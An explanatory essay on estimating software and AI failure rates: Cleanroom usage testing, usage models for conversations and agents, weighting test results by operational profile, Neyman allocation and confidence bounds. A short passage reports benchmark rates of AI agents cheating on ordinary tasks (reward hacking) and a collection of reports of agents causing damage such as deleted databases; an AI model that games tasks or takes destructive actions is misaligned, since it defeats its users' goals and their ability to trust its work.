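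Comparisons with other methods are harder to judge. Mills writes that the first NASA project had one-fifth the failure rate of related systems, while Linger reports a 50% improvement in quality for the same project. Mills also cites a University of Maryland experiment in which 15 student teams worked on a small project using either Cleanroom or traditional methods. The Cleanroom teams did better at producing reliable software. Most of the other evidence comes from people promoting Cleanroom.

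### Is usage testing thirty times as effective?

Mills argues that fixing the next fault found by usage testing lengthens the mean time to failure about 30 times as much as fixing the next fault found by coverage testing. The calculation uses Adams's data on how rarely most faults cause failures. For fault class i, eᵢ is the percentage of faults in the class, fᵢ is the percentage of failures they cause, and Mᵢ is the mean time between failures from one such fault, in thousands of months.

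Like Cobb and Mills before, Mills assumes that coverage testing is equally likely to find any fault. The next one then comes from class i with probability proportional to eᵢ, and its repair lowers the failure rate by 1/Mᵢ. Usage testing finds faults in proportion to the failures they cause, so fᵢ replaces eᵢ:

- Coverage testing: Σ eᵢ/Mᵢ = 77.3
- Usage testing: Σ fᵢ/Mᵢ = 2,306

The ratio of the sum for usage testing to the sum for coverage testing is about 30. Cobb and Mills had earlier given a factor of 21, but that was only the sum for usage testing. Dividing it by their sum for coverage testing also gives about 30.

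The most active class contributes almost four-fifths of the usage total but contains only 0.5% of the faults. The advantage therefore shrinks as testing proceeds. If programmers had repaired every fault in the two most active classes, the same calculation would give a ratio of about 8.

The comparison is also between repairs, not between tests. Frankl and colleagues showed that well-aimed tests can find a rare fault much sooner than usage testing does. In an anecdote from Mills, an operating-systems group had used coverage testing for weeks, and its system still crashed every few seconds. The group then spent a weekend running recorded customer work and repairing the faults this exposed, after which the time between crashes rose to minutes. This fits the early stage of testing, when the most active faults are still there. The factor of 30 is a calculation, and nobody measured it by testing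 the same program both ways.

### Beizer's objections

Beizer (1997), in *Cleanroom process model*, objected that Cleanroom had had two decades of favourable publicity without becoming mainstream. Inspections, structured programming and coverage tools had all become common in the same period. Beizer agreed with much of the method but called its attack on unit testing, in which programmers test small parts of a program separately, a source of "dangerous malpractice". The University of Washington's *Counterclaims*, a lecture slide on Beizer's criticisms, adds doubts about whether the comparisons were fair, why anyone should trust reliability models so much, and how testers could get good models of use.

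Mills and Linger had already defended the ban on unit testing. Mills wrote that at least 15% of the repairs programmers make while debugging introduce a new fault. Linger argued that a unit test checks one path through the code, while a proof covers all of them. Neither argument requires a ban, because developers could run unit tests and then review each repair as strictly as the original code.

Poore and Trammell, writing two years after Beizer, took a more moderate position. They recommended starting with tests that cover every transition in the usage model, if the team has the resources, and adding special tests for critical situations. They kept random testing for estimating reliability. They also conceded that these methods were not widely used. STSC, the US Air Force's software support centre, was cautious too. Its *Cleanroom Pamphlet* advises each organisation to evaluate the method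 for itself.

The most serious objection for anyone who wants a failure rate is that use is hard to model. When testers know nothing about what users do next, Poore and Trammell advise giving every possible next state the same probability. This keeps testers from claiming knowledge they don't have, but it can still misrepresent use. In Poore and Trammell's example of a system with 17 states, an average session visits 23 states under equal probabilities and 40 under the probabilities for one environment. The number of paths worth considering rises from about 7 million to 110 billion. If failures depend on the path, a reliability estimate made under one set of probabilities may not hold under the other.

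IBM's storage division avoided much of this guesswork by using recordings of customers' commands. It tested some products with up to five usage models, including one for normal use and one for hardware faults. Poore and Trammell say this reduced testing effort and improved reliability in the field, but they give no figures.

### Conversations and AI agents

The developers of Cleanroom worked on menus, flight software and tape drives, long before conversational AI. Like those systems, an AI assistant in a conversation or an agent carrying out a multi-step task can fail because of what happened in earlier turns or steps.

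Suppose an assistant fails on 1% of new questions, 2% of first requests to revise an answer and 10% of second requests to revise the same answer. One user asks a question, requests a revision, then asks another question and requests a revision of that answer. If failures are independent given these rates, the chance of at least one failure is 5.9%. Another user asks both questions first and then requests two revisions of the same answer. This session has a 13.6% chance of at least one failure, although both sessions contain two questions and two revision requests. A usage model can generate both kinds of session in realistic proportions if it has separate states for first and second revisions.

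In a Markov chain, the next step depends only on the current state, so if the past matters, the modeller must build it into that state. Poore and Trammell call this *state-splitting*. Whittaker and Thomason did this in their menu program by giving each menu position two versions, one for before the user selected a project and one for after. This works when only a few facts about the past matter. With ten independent yes-or-no facts, each state would need up to 1,024 versions.

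An assistant's answer may depend on anything earlier in the conversation. A user may say in the first message that no email should go to a client, and the assistant may forget this 30 messages later. Even a usage model that tracked only the last five messages, and sorted them into just ten kinds, would need up to 100,000 states. Poore and Trammell considered 2,000 states large in 1999. A modern computer can handle far more, but testers would still need enough recorded conversations to estimate the probabilities for each state.

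Ignoring memory can make long sessions look much safer than they are. If an agent fails on 0.1% of its first ten steps and 1% of later ones, 66% of 50-step tasks would finish without a failure. Testers who ran only ten-step tasks and assumed that the failure rate stayed the same would predict 95%.

Testers can avoid part of this problem by treating the whole session as one demand. They use the chain to generate the user's side, let the assistant or agent run to the end, and count the sessions that fail. They no longer have to assume that failures depend only on the current state, though the chain must still describe users well. Describing users is harder for an assistant than for a tape drive, because a user's next message depends on what the assistant has just written. If a new version gives worse answers, users will make more corrections, so the transition probabilities change with the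 software.

Poore and Trammell warn that some systems have too many significant paths to test adequately at an affordable cost. Their example is a display that lets users switch from any task to any other, which is much more expensive to test than one that restricts their choices. An agent that can use any of its tools at any step is hard to test for the same reason.

A tester can keep the model manageable by using broad states, such as "first request", "correction" and "tool error". Each state will then contain demands of very different difficulty, so the tester still needs failure rates for the conditions within each state and a way to combine them.

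## How are condition-specific AI failure rates combined into one figure?

As with the invoicing program, an assessor can multiply each condition's failure rate by the share of demands in that condition, then add the results. The right shares can be hard to get because an AI system's failure rate often depends on several factors at once, while usage data may describe each factor only separately.

### A support assistant with four conditions

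Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about documents they upload. Its testers suspect that the language of the request and the length of the document both matter, so they define four conditions and measure a failure rate for each. The numbers here are invented:

| | Short document | Long document |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 4% |
| Other language | 2% | 20% |

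The company knows that 80% of requests are in English and that 70% involve short documents. It could multiply these figures to get the share of each condition, so English requests with short documents would make up 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the total. This assumes the two factors are independent, meaning that long documents make up the same share of requests in every language.

Now suppose someone counts the logged requests and finds that customers who write in other languages mostly upload long contracts. The two sets of shares give different results:

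| Condition | Failure rate | Share if independent | Contribution to Q | Share in the logs | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 1% | 56% | 0.56% | 65% | 0.65% |
| English, long | 4% | 24% | 0.96% | 15% | 0.60% |
| Other, short | 2% | 14% | 0.28% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Other, long | 20% | 6% | 1.20% | 15% | 3.00% |
| Total | | 100% | 3.00% | 100% | 4.35% |

Both sets have 80% English requests and 70% short documents. But the true failure rate is 4.35%, while the company would have reported 3.0%. Over 100,000 requests, the difference is 1,350 more failures than the company expected.

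If the company averaged the four test results without weighting them by usage, it would get 6.75%. That figure would be correct only for customers who used the system equally often in all four conditions.

### Why totals for each factor are not enough

Statisticians call the shares of the four combinations *joint frequencies*, and the totals for each factor *marginal frequencies*. The totals leave one number undecided. Call it x, the share of requests that are in another language and involve a long document. The other shares follow from it: 0.5 + x for short English documents, 0.3 − x for long English ones and 0.2 − x for short ones in other languages. Putting these into the sum gives

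Q = 0.021 + 0.15x.

Since x can be anything from 0 to 0.2, Q can be anything from 2.1% to 5.1%. A company that has only the totals could report that range. To report a single figure instead, the company needs to find x, for example by labelling a random sample of requests for both factors.

The coefficient 0.15 is calculated from the failure rates as 1% − 4% − 2% + 20% = 15 percentage points, and it measures how strongly language and length interact. If the last rate had been 5% instead of 20%, the effects of the two factors would have added up, the coefficient would have been zero, and Q would have been 2.1% whatever the value of x. Testers who vary one factor at a time never try a long document in another language, so they can't tell whether the factors interact.

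Pooling the test results by one factor causes a related error. Suppose the testers ran equal numbers of tests in all four conditions but kept only the failure rates by language, 2.5% for English and 11% for other languages. Weighting these by 80% and 20% gives 4.2%. If they had kept only the rates by length, 1.5% and 12%, weighting by 70% and 30% would give 4.65%. Both differ from the correct 4.35% because each pooled rate reflects the test's equal mix of the other factor.

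### Base rates and multipliers

When there are many factors, there may be too many combinations to test. Analysts sometimes instead estimate a base rate and multiply it by a number for each unfavourable condition. Nuclear risk analysts estimate human error this way, with multipliers for factors such as stress and time pressure.

For the assistant, the base rate would be 1%, with a multiplier of 4 for a long document and 2 for another language. Averaged over all requests, the length multiplier is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9, and the language multiplier is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. Multiplying the base rate by these averages gives 1% × 1.9 × 1.2 = 2.28%, which is the overall failure rate only if long documents are equally common among requests in another language and the rest.

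That is wrong even if the multipliers are exactly right, because the average of a product is not generally the product of the averages. For two multipliers X and Y,

average of XY = (average of X) × (average of Y) + covariance of X and Y.

The covariance is positive if the two multipliers tend to be high together. With the shares in the logs, the average product is 0.65 × 1 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.15 × 8 = 2.55, so the multipliers imply a failure rate of 2.55%.

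The error can be much larger when the multipliers are large. Suppose an operator's base error rate is 0.1%. Stress and shortage of time each occur in 10% of tasks, and each multiplies the rate by ten, so each has an average multiplier of 1.9. Using these averages gives a rate of 0.1% × 1.9 × 1.9 = 0.36%. But if the two always occur together, as they might in an emergency, the rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%, about three times as high.

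The multipliers may also be wrong. In the assistant's case, they predict a failure rate of 8% for long documents in other languages, but the testers measured 20%. Correcting this adds another 1.8 percentage points and brings the figure to 4.35%, almost twice the original 2.28%.

An analyst can avoid the averaging error without a table of every combination of conditions by applying the multipliers to each logged request and averaging the resulting failure rates. The average then reflects how often conditions occur together in the logs. The analyst still has to test some of the combinations to find out whether multiplying is justified.

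### Choosing the conditions

Conditions form a partition, so they must not overlap. If an assessor used "long documents" and "legal documents" as conditions, a long contract would be counted twice. The assessor could instead use the four combinations of long or short and legal or non-legal, or write a rule that assigns each document to one condition.

The conditions must also cover every demand. Suppose 5% of the assistant's requests contain photographs, which nobody tested, and the other 95% fail 4.35% of the time. The tested requests contribute 4.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate, Q, and the requests with photographs could contribute from 0 to 5 points, so Q is between 4.1% and 9.1%. Leaving out the requests with photographs and rescaling the other shares to 100% would give 4.35%, which is correct only if requests with photographs fail as often as the rest.

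Each condition must be recognisable in field data by the same rule used in the tests. "Questions the customer has misunderstood" might predict failures well, but a log may not show the misunderstanding. "Long" is easier to recognise, but it has to mean the same thing in the tests and the field data. If the testers counted pages and the logs record file size, a scanned two-page letter could be classed as short in the tests and long in the field.

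Finally, the demands within a condition should be about equally likely to fail. If the company merged its two conditions for short documents, the merged failure rate would lie between 1% and 2% whatever the mix of languages. Short documents make up 70% of requests, so a wrong mix could change Q by at most 0.7 percentage points. Merging the two conditions for long documents would be riskier because their failure rates are 4% and 20%. A wrong mix there could change Q by up to 4.8 points, even though long documents make up only 30% of requests.

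Splitting conditions more finely makes each one more uniform but leaves fewer tests for each. Six factors with three levels each produce 729 combinations, so 10,000 tests would provide fewer than 14 per combination on average. A split makes sense where failure rates differ sharply and the condition is common enough to affect the total.

### Thousands of small cells

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presented an early method for AI systems. The method estimates the probability that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into classes, will mislabel the next picture it receives. It divides the possible inputs into extremely small conditions, called *cells*, and uses the familiar formula Q = Σ pᵢqᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i and qᵢ is the probability that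 the classifier mislabels an input from that cell.

The method has four steps:

1. *Divide the inputs into cells.* The assessor measures how close together two inputs from different classes can be and makes the cells smaller than that. All inputs in a cell should then have the same correct label, so one labelled example can serve as the oracle for the whole cell.
2. *Estimate the profile.* The assessor collects n examples of real inputs, X₁ to Xₙ, and places a small bell-shaped curve over each. In one dimension, the estimated density at a point x is f(x) = (1 ÷ nh) Σⱼ K((x − Xⱼ) ÷ h), where K is the shape of the curve and h sets its width. This is called *kernel density estimation*. Multiplying the density at a cell's centre by the cell's volume gives pᵢ. The examples used in this step don't need labels.
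3. *Measure each cell's failure rate.* The assessor runs the classifier on random inputs from the cell and counts the wrong answers.
4. *Add up the weighted failure rates.*

In step 3, many cells have no labelled example. For these, Zhao and colleagues treat the classifier's own most common answer as correct. They acknowledge that if the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the method records no failures. If a cell contains examples with different labels, they set its failure rate to 100%.

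They tried the method on three sets of points in a square and on two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs).

| Data | Error on the ordinary test set | Average over cells, equal weights | Average over cells, weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from a Siemens challenge | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| First synthetic set of points | 8.0% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
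| Second synthetic set of points | 0.8% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

In the Siemens data, the boundary between the classes ran near the middle of the square, where inputs were most common, so weighting by the profile raised the failure rate by almost two-thirds. For MNIST, weighting cut the rate by about two-thirds because the most common cells were safer than average. For CIFAR10, weighting hardly changed the rate, which a later paper attributes to a fairly even profile.

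The image results were higher than the ordinary test errors because the method also tests small variations of each picture, which these classifiers handled badly. The test error and the cell averages therefore measure different things, and only the last two columns show the effect of the weights.

Dividing a square into 62,500 cells is feasible, but an MNIST image has 784 pixels. Splitting each pixel's brightness into just two levels would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, a number with 237 digits. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a neural network to compress each MNIST image to eight numbers and each CIFAR10 image to sixteen. They divided this smaller space into cells and tested only the most probable ones, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR10. At the speeds they report, testing the cells one after another would take about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR10. They suggest that an assessor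 could test enough cells to cover 99% of use and assume that every input in the remaining 1% fails, which would add one percentage point to Q.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the method to larger problems. They sampled small regions around the collected images and weighted each region by its estimated density. This seems to count frequency twice, because common kinds of image already appear more often in the sample if it represents real use, as the method assumes. For example, if a model fails on 1% of the images of one kind, which make up 90% of the total, and on 10% of the images of an equally varied kind, which make up the rest, the correct failure rate is 1.9%, but weighting the sample by density would give 1.1%.

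Dong and colleagues studied a simulated underwater vehicle that recognised objects such as pipes and oil barrels, and a real ground robot that recognised five traffic signs. The underwater vehicle's estimated profile was fairly even, so the weighted and unweighted results were similar. *Adversarial training*, in which developers train a model on pictures altered to mislead it, improved the vehicle's results. But it lowered the ground robot's score on a standard measure of detection accuracy from 0.98 to nearly 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can outweigh the benefit of handling altered pictures better.

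Both versions of the method need a collection of inputs that represents real use. Developers often balance their training data so that a model sees enough examples of every class, which makes rare classes look common. MNIST and CIFAR10 are research collections, so the 3.7% figure for MNIST illustrates the effect of weighting but doesn't predict the failure rate of any particular service.

The method also seems unlikely to work for a language model. A slightly altered picture of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, but adding the word "not" to a request can reverse the correct answer. Assessors of language models generally use broader conditions, such as types of task.

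### Weighting a language model's test results

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* combines test results in two stages, using a method called HIP-LLM. It divides use into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divides each domain into subdomains. If W is a domain's share of all use and Ω is a subdomain's share of its domain, then

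domain failure rate = Σ Ω × (subdomain failure rate),
overall failure rate = Σ W × (domain failure rate).

(The paper adds up success rates instead, which is equivalent.) The two-level calculation gives the same result as a single sum in which each subdomain has the weight W × Ω. The shares in the second level must describe use within each domain. For the support assistant, 81% of English requests involve short documents, but only 25% of requests in other languages do. Applying the overall figure of 70% to both would again assume that language and document length are independent, and would give the wrong result of 3.0%.

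HIP-LLM also calculates ranges for the results to reflect uncertainty about the failure rates. The calculations below use only the raw test scores.

The researchers tested four models on two coding tests and two reading tests. GPT-4o's scores of 90.9% and 55.2%, mentioned earlier, came from BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, a multiple-choice reading test at high-school level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0% on the same tests. They then assumed three different mixes of the two reading tests, which imply these failure rates:

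| Share of BoolQ questions | Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 48.3% | 51.7% | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| 10% | 90% | 41.2% | 15.4% |

GPT-4o's failure rate changes by 29 percentage points between the first mix and the last, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's changes by only 5. The mix can also change which model has the lower failure rate. On these scores, GPT-4o's would be lower if fewer than 3% of questions came from RACE-H. But its lead on BoolQ is less than one percentage point and could be due to chance.

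OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, so these failure rates are not current. GPT-4o's score on RACE-H is also in some doubt. In the paper's table of scores, GPT-4o is far below Claude Haiku 3.5, which scored 85.9%, but in the discussion of the results it ranks higher.

The researchers had no operational data, so they based the middle of the three mixes on the number of questions in each dataset and chose the other two to show the effect of changing the mix. They also used question counts to weight the model as a whole, at 14.9% for coding and 85.1% for reasoning. With these weights, the raw scores give overall failure rates of about 32% for GPT-4o and 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Weighting the four tests equally would give about 41% and 33%, mainly because both models did worse on the coding tests, which would then count for half the total. A dataset's size depends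 on how many questions its creators wrote or collected, so there is no particular reason to think either set of weights represents users.

The researchers also calculate the probability that a model completes n tasks in a row without a failure, which is (1 − Q)ⁿ if each task is drawn independently from the mix. With an even mix of the two reading tests, GPT-4o would answer ten questions in a row correctly about 4% of the time. But suppose half the users ask only BoolQ questions and half ask only RACE-H questions. The failure rate for a random user's next question is the same, but about 19% of users would get ten correct answers in a row, nearly all of them BoolQ users. The overall failure rate therefore isn't enough to predict runs of successes when users have different mixes of tasks.

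### What if every test counts equally?

Publishers of AI tests often report a simple average. For example, the security company Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of how AI models behave on its safety tests. The tracker's "Reward Hacking" benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Each scenario therefore counts for 4% of the average, however often people give agents that kind of task.

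Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a cheating rate of 8.0% across 25 scenarios. It might have cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario, or in every run of two scenarios and never in the others. In the first case, a user's mix of tasks would not affect the rate they saw. In the second, their rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how much of their work resembled those two scenarios.

A very low average is more informative. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 0.8% across the 25 scenarios, so its rates add up to about 20 percentage points. Its cheating rate therefore can't exceed about 20% in any one scenario or in any mix of them, though it could be higher on a task unlike any of these scenarios.

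Equal weights are reasonable for comparing models when nobody knows how people will use the models, and they prevent a publisher from choosing weights that favour one model. They produce a failure rate for an imaginary user who spends equal time on all 25 scenarios. To adapt it to a real user, an assessor would need the 25 separate rates and that user's mix of tasks.

### Accounting for severity

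The overall failure rate counts a misspelt name the same as an invented refund policy, so an assessor may want a separate rate for each severity class, weighted by the same operational profile.

Suppose the support assistant's failures are either minor or severe. The table uses the shares from the logs:

| Condition | Share | Minor failures | Severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 65% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
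| English, long | 15% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| Other, short | 5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Other, long | 15% | 19.0% | 1.0% |
| Overall | | 4.08% | 0.27% |

The alternative is to put a cost on each class and calculate an *expected loss*. If a minor failure costs the company £2 in staff time and a severe one costs £200, the expected loss per request is

0.0408 × £2 + 0.0027 × £200 = £0.08 + £0.54 = £0.62.

Severe failures are 6% of all failures here but cause 87% of the loss. A company that wanted to reduce its losses would therefore concentrate on severe failures.

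An expected loss is convenient for comparing products, but improvements in one class of failure can hide deterioration in another. Suppose an update reduces minor failures from 4.08% to 1.08% and raises severe ones from 0.27% to 0.30%. Total failures fall by more than two-thirds and the expected loss stays the same, but severe failures become 11% more common. If the company considers that unacceptable, it needs a separate limit for severe failures. With separate limits, the company also doesn't have to put a price on injuries or deaths.

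*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) provides evidence that models with similar error rates can differ in how severe their errors are. Wang gave 21 open-weight models 10,000 questions on eight subjects. AI judges rated each answer from 0 for correct to 4 for a confident fabrication, and three people checked a sample. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6%, which is high partly because the test includes trap questions. But as severity increased, the number of errors fell much more slowly for DeepSeek-V3.2. In the upper part of the scale, the fitted curves imply that each extra point of severity reduces the number of errors to 22% of its previous level for DeepSeek-V3.2 and to 8% for Ministral-14B.

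Wang's results also suggest that assessors should measure severity separately in each condition. The subjects that produced the most severe errors mostly differed from model to model. When Wang used errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones, the prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models. The support company could make a similar mistake if it measured severity only on short English documents and applied the same split to everything else.

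The rating scale can also affect the result. Among the cases Wang checked at the middle of the scale, AI judges rated errors too severely about a third of the time, compared with 14% for human raters. When Wang reduced the scale from nine levels to five, the ranking of the models changed almost completely. Before testing, a team should therefore define its severity classes by their consequences for users and check that different raters apply them the same way.

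Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, has four classes of this kind:

| Class | Definition | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No real damage | 40.7% |
| Minor | Recoverable loss | 38.1% |
| Significant | Real cost to recover | 17.1% |
| Severe | Irreversible or critical harm | 3.4% |

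The remaining 0.7% have no rating. The definitions would suit many AI agents, but an assessor can't use the percentages as failure rates. The percentages are shares of reported incidents, and people may be more likely to report a deleted database than a clumsy edit. To calculate a failure rate for each class, the assessor would also have to count the tasks that went well.

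## How much confidence can the combined figure carry?

The support assistant's overall failure rate of 4.35% came from tests in four conditions. If the testers drew new requests and ran the tests again, they would get a slightly different figure. The *standard error* measures how much the figure typically varies from one sample to the next.

If the testers draw nᵢ requests at random from condition i, and the tests are independent, the measured failure rate for that condition has a variance of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/nᵢ. Weighting the rate by pᵢ multiplies its variance by pᵢ². Adding up the variances and taking the square root gives

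standard error of Q = √(Σ pᵢ²qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/nᵢ).

Suppose the company ran 400 tests in proportion to use, so 260 were on short English documents, 60 on long English ones, 20 on short ones in other languages and 60 on long ones in other languages. The standard error is then 0.96 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 2.5% to 6.2%. Long documents in other languages make up only 15% of use but contribute almost two-thirds of the variance.

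The upper end of the interval matters most when someone decides whether a system is good enough. Zhao gives an invented example of a customer-support service that is acceptable only if it fails seriously in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. The estimated failure rate is 1.8%, but the 95% upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support accepting the service, though its true failure rate may still be below 2.5%.

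### Where should the tests go?

The company can get a more precise figure from the same 400 tests by distributing them differently:

| Condition | Share of use | In proportion to use | Equal numbers | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 65% | 260 | 100 | 161 |
| English, long | 15% | 60 | 100 | 73 |
| Other, short | 5% | 20 | 100 | 17 |
| Other, long | 15% | 60 | 100 | 149 |
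| Standard error of Q (points) | | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

The best allocation makes nᵢ proportional to pᵢ√(qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)), a rule that goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1934. It puts more tests where use is common and the outcome is hard to predict. If the company instead allocated tests in proportion to use, it would need about 573 tests to reach the same precision.

The rule is hard to apply because, as *TS-Neyman* notes, testers need to know how variable each condition is and have to learn this from the same tests. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses a pilot of ten tests per condition. Ten tests of short English documents have a 90% chance of producing no failures, which would make the estimated variability zero. The method avoids this by adding half a failure and half a success to each pilot result.

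Suppose the company's pilot finds two failures among long documents in other languages and none elsewhere. Allocating the remaining 360 tests by this method gives a standard error of about 0.84 points, close to the best possible 0.81.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, use a smaller model instead of a pilot. The smaller model answers every question ten times, and the researchers group the questions by how much its answers vary. They use that variation to decide how many of the larger model's answers to check in each group. With 70 checked answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with choosing questions at random, which corresponds to an interval about 15% narrower.

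### Why is it fair to test the risky conditions more?

Under the best allocation, the testers would expect about 35 failures in 400 tests, or 8.7%. That is twice the assistant's true failure rate, because long documents in other languages make up 37% of the tests but 15% of use.

Weighting each condition's failure rate by its share of use removes this bias, as with Fone Follower's extra recovery tests, because running more tests in a condition doesn't change the failure rate testers should expect there. Liu and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate is unbiased however the tests are divided among groups, as long as every group gets at least one test and testers choose at random within each group.

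Too much oversampling makes the combined figure less precise. If the company ran 370 of its 400 tests on long documents in other languages and ten in each of the other conditions, the standard error would rise to 2.3 points. Each test on a short English document would then count for 26 times its share of the tests. Zhao recommends checking for extreme weights like these, and for parts of real use that the tests don't cover, since weighting can't make up for missing results.

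### What if the weights are wrong?

The standard error above assumes that the company knows the shares exactly. Suppose that 5% of all requests are really long documents in other languages that the company counted as short English ones. Their failure rate is 20% instead of 1%, so Q rises by

0.05 × (0.20 − 0.01) = 0.0095, or 0.95 points.

The 0.95-point error from the wrong shares is about as large as the standard error from 400 tests. With 40,000 tests, the standard error would fall to about 0.1 points, but the error from the wrong shares would not change.

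Better usage data can reduce this error. Estimating the shares by labelling m randomly chosen requests adds about (Σ pᵢqᵢ² − Q²)/m to the variance of Q. The standard error rises from 0.96 to 1.17 points with 100 labelled requests, and to 0.99 with 1,000. The estimated shares apply only to the period the requests came from.

When a company can't estimate the shares precisely, Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles. Suppose the company believes that between 10% and 20% of requests are long documents in other languages, with short English documents making up the difference. The estimate of Q then ranges from 3.4% to 5.3%. Together, the 95% intervals for these profiles span 1.9% to 7.6%. With 40,000 tests, they would still span 3.2% to 5.5%.

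### What if no test fails?

If every test passes, the measured failure rates and the standard error from the formula are all zero, but this doesn't prove that the system never fails. Assessors of safety-critical systems often face this situation because they usually require a long run of tests without a failure.

At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the computer-based primary protection system had to shut the reactor down when measurements left their safe range. Testers ran it on 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³. If N independent tests all pass, the upper bound q on the pfd satisfies (1 − q)ᴺ = α, where 1 − α is the confidence level. For small q, this gives q ≈ ln(1/α)/N. With 5,000 passes and 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6 ÷ 5,000 = 0.00092, just below the claimed 10⁻³.

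Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, list the assumptions that the safety standard IEC 61508 attaches to this calculation:

1. The tests have the same distribution as demands in operation.
2. The tests are independent with respect to the cause of a failure.
3. There is an adequate way of detecting failures.
4. There are more than 100 tests.
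5. No test fails.

A reactor protection system can meet most of these conditions. It normally resets after each shutdown, so one test need not affect the next. The oracle is simple because every simulated incident should shut the reactor down. Thousands of tests are still necessary, and if one fails, engineers correct the software and start again from zero.

Starting again after a repair is less conservative than keeping the failure and the earlier passes in the calculation and assuming that the repair did not change the software's reliability. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites Littlewood and Wright, who showed this in 1997.

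The first assumption is harder to meet because nobody knows exactly how often each type of incident will occur. Bishop and Povyakalo therefore worked out a bound for cases where the mix of incidents in testing differs from the mix in operation.

### A bound for a different mix of demands

Suppose testers run nᵢ tests in each condition i and all the tests pass. If the failure rates are q₁, q₂ and so on, the probability of this result is the product of the terms (1 − qᵢ)^nᵢ. The assessor rules out any set of failure rates that would make the result less probable than α.

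Since 1 − qᵢ is never greater than e^(−qᵢ), every set of rates that remains must satisfy

Σ nᵢqᵢ ≤ ln(1/α).

The right-hand side is about 3.0 for 95% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. The overall failure rate can then be written as

Q = Σ pᵢqᵢ = Σ (pᵢ/nᵢ) × nᵢqᵢ.

None of the ratios pᵢ/nᵢ can exceed the largest one, so

Q ≤ max(pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α).

In the worst case, all the failures are in the condition with the fewest tests relative to its share of use. If the tests match the operational profile, each condition's share of use divided by its number of tests is 1/N, where N is the total number of tests, and the bound is the usual ln(1/α)/N.

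The approximation in the second step makes the bound slightly too high. The bound can be much too high if the worst condition has fewer than ln(1/α) tests, because reaching it would then require a failure rate above 100% in that condition. At 99% confidence, five tests in that condition are enough to prevent this.

The formula also shows that the best allocation for estimating Q may not give the lowest upper bound when no test fails. Suppose none of the support assistant's 400 tests produces a severe failure. Allocating the tests in proportion to use gives a 95% upper bound of 0.75% on the severe failure rate. The allocation that gave the smallest standard error raises the bound to 1.2%, because short English documents make up 65% of use but received only 161 of the tests.

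### Six tests for a tenth of use

Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate the bound at 95% confidence with 3,000 failure-free tests across five classes of demand. At first the tests match the operational profile, and the bound is just under 0.001. Then ten percentage points of use shift from class 5 to class 3. The last two columns show pᵢ/nᵢ × ln(1/α) for each class under the new profile, and the largest value in each column is the bound on Q.

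| Class | Tests | Original share | New share | Result with the original tests | Result with 300 more tests in class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 0.0509 | 0.0010 |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |

The bound rises to 0.051. An exact calculation gives 0.040, which is still 40 times the original. Class 3 passed all six of its tests, but a class that failed 39% of the time would still pass all six 5% of the time. If class 3 makes up 10.2% of demands and fails at that rate, the overall failure rate is about 4%.

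This doesn't mean the system has become 40 times less reliable. The system might never fail on class 3, but six tests are too few to rule out a high failure rate. By the approximate formula, the 3,000 tests now support no stronger a claim than 59 tests in the right proportions would.

An earlier formula by Ehrenberger averages the ratios pᵢ/nᵢ, weighted by use, instead of taking the largest. It would give about 0.006 here, much less than the exact 0.040. Bishop and Povyakalo warn that this formula can produce bounds that are too low.

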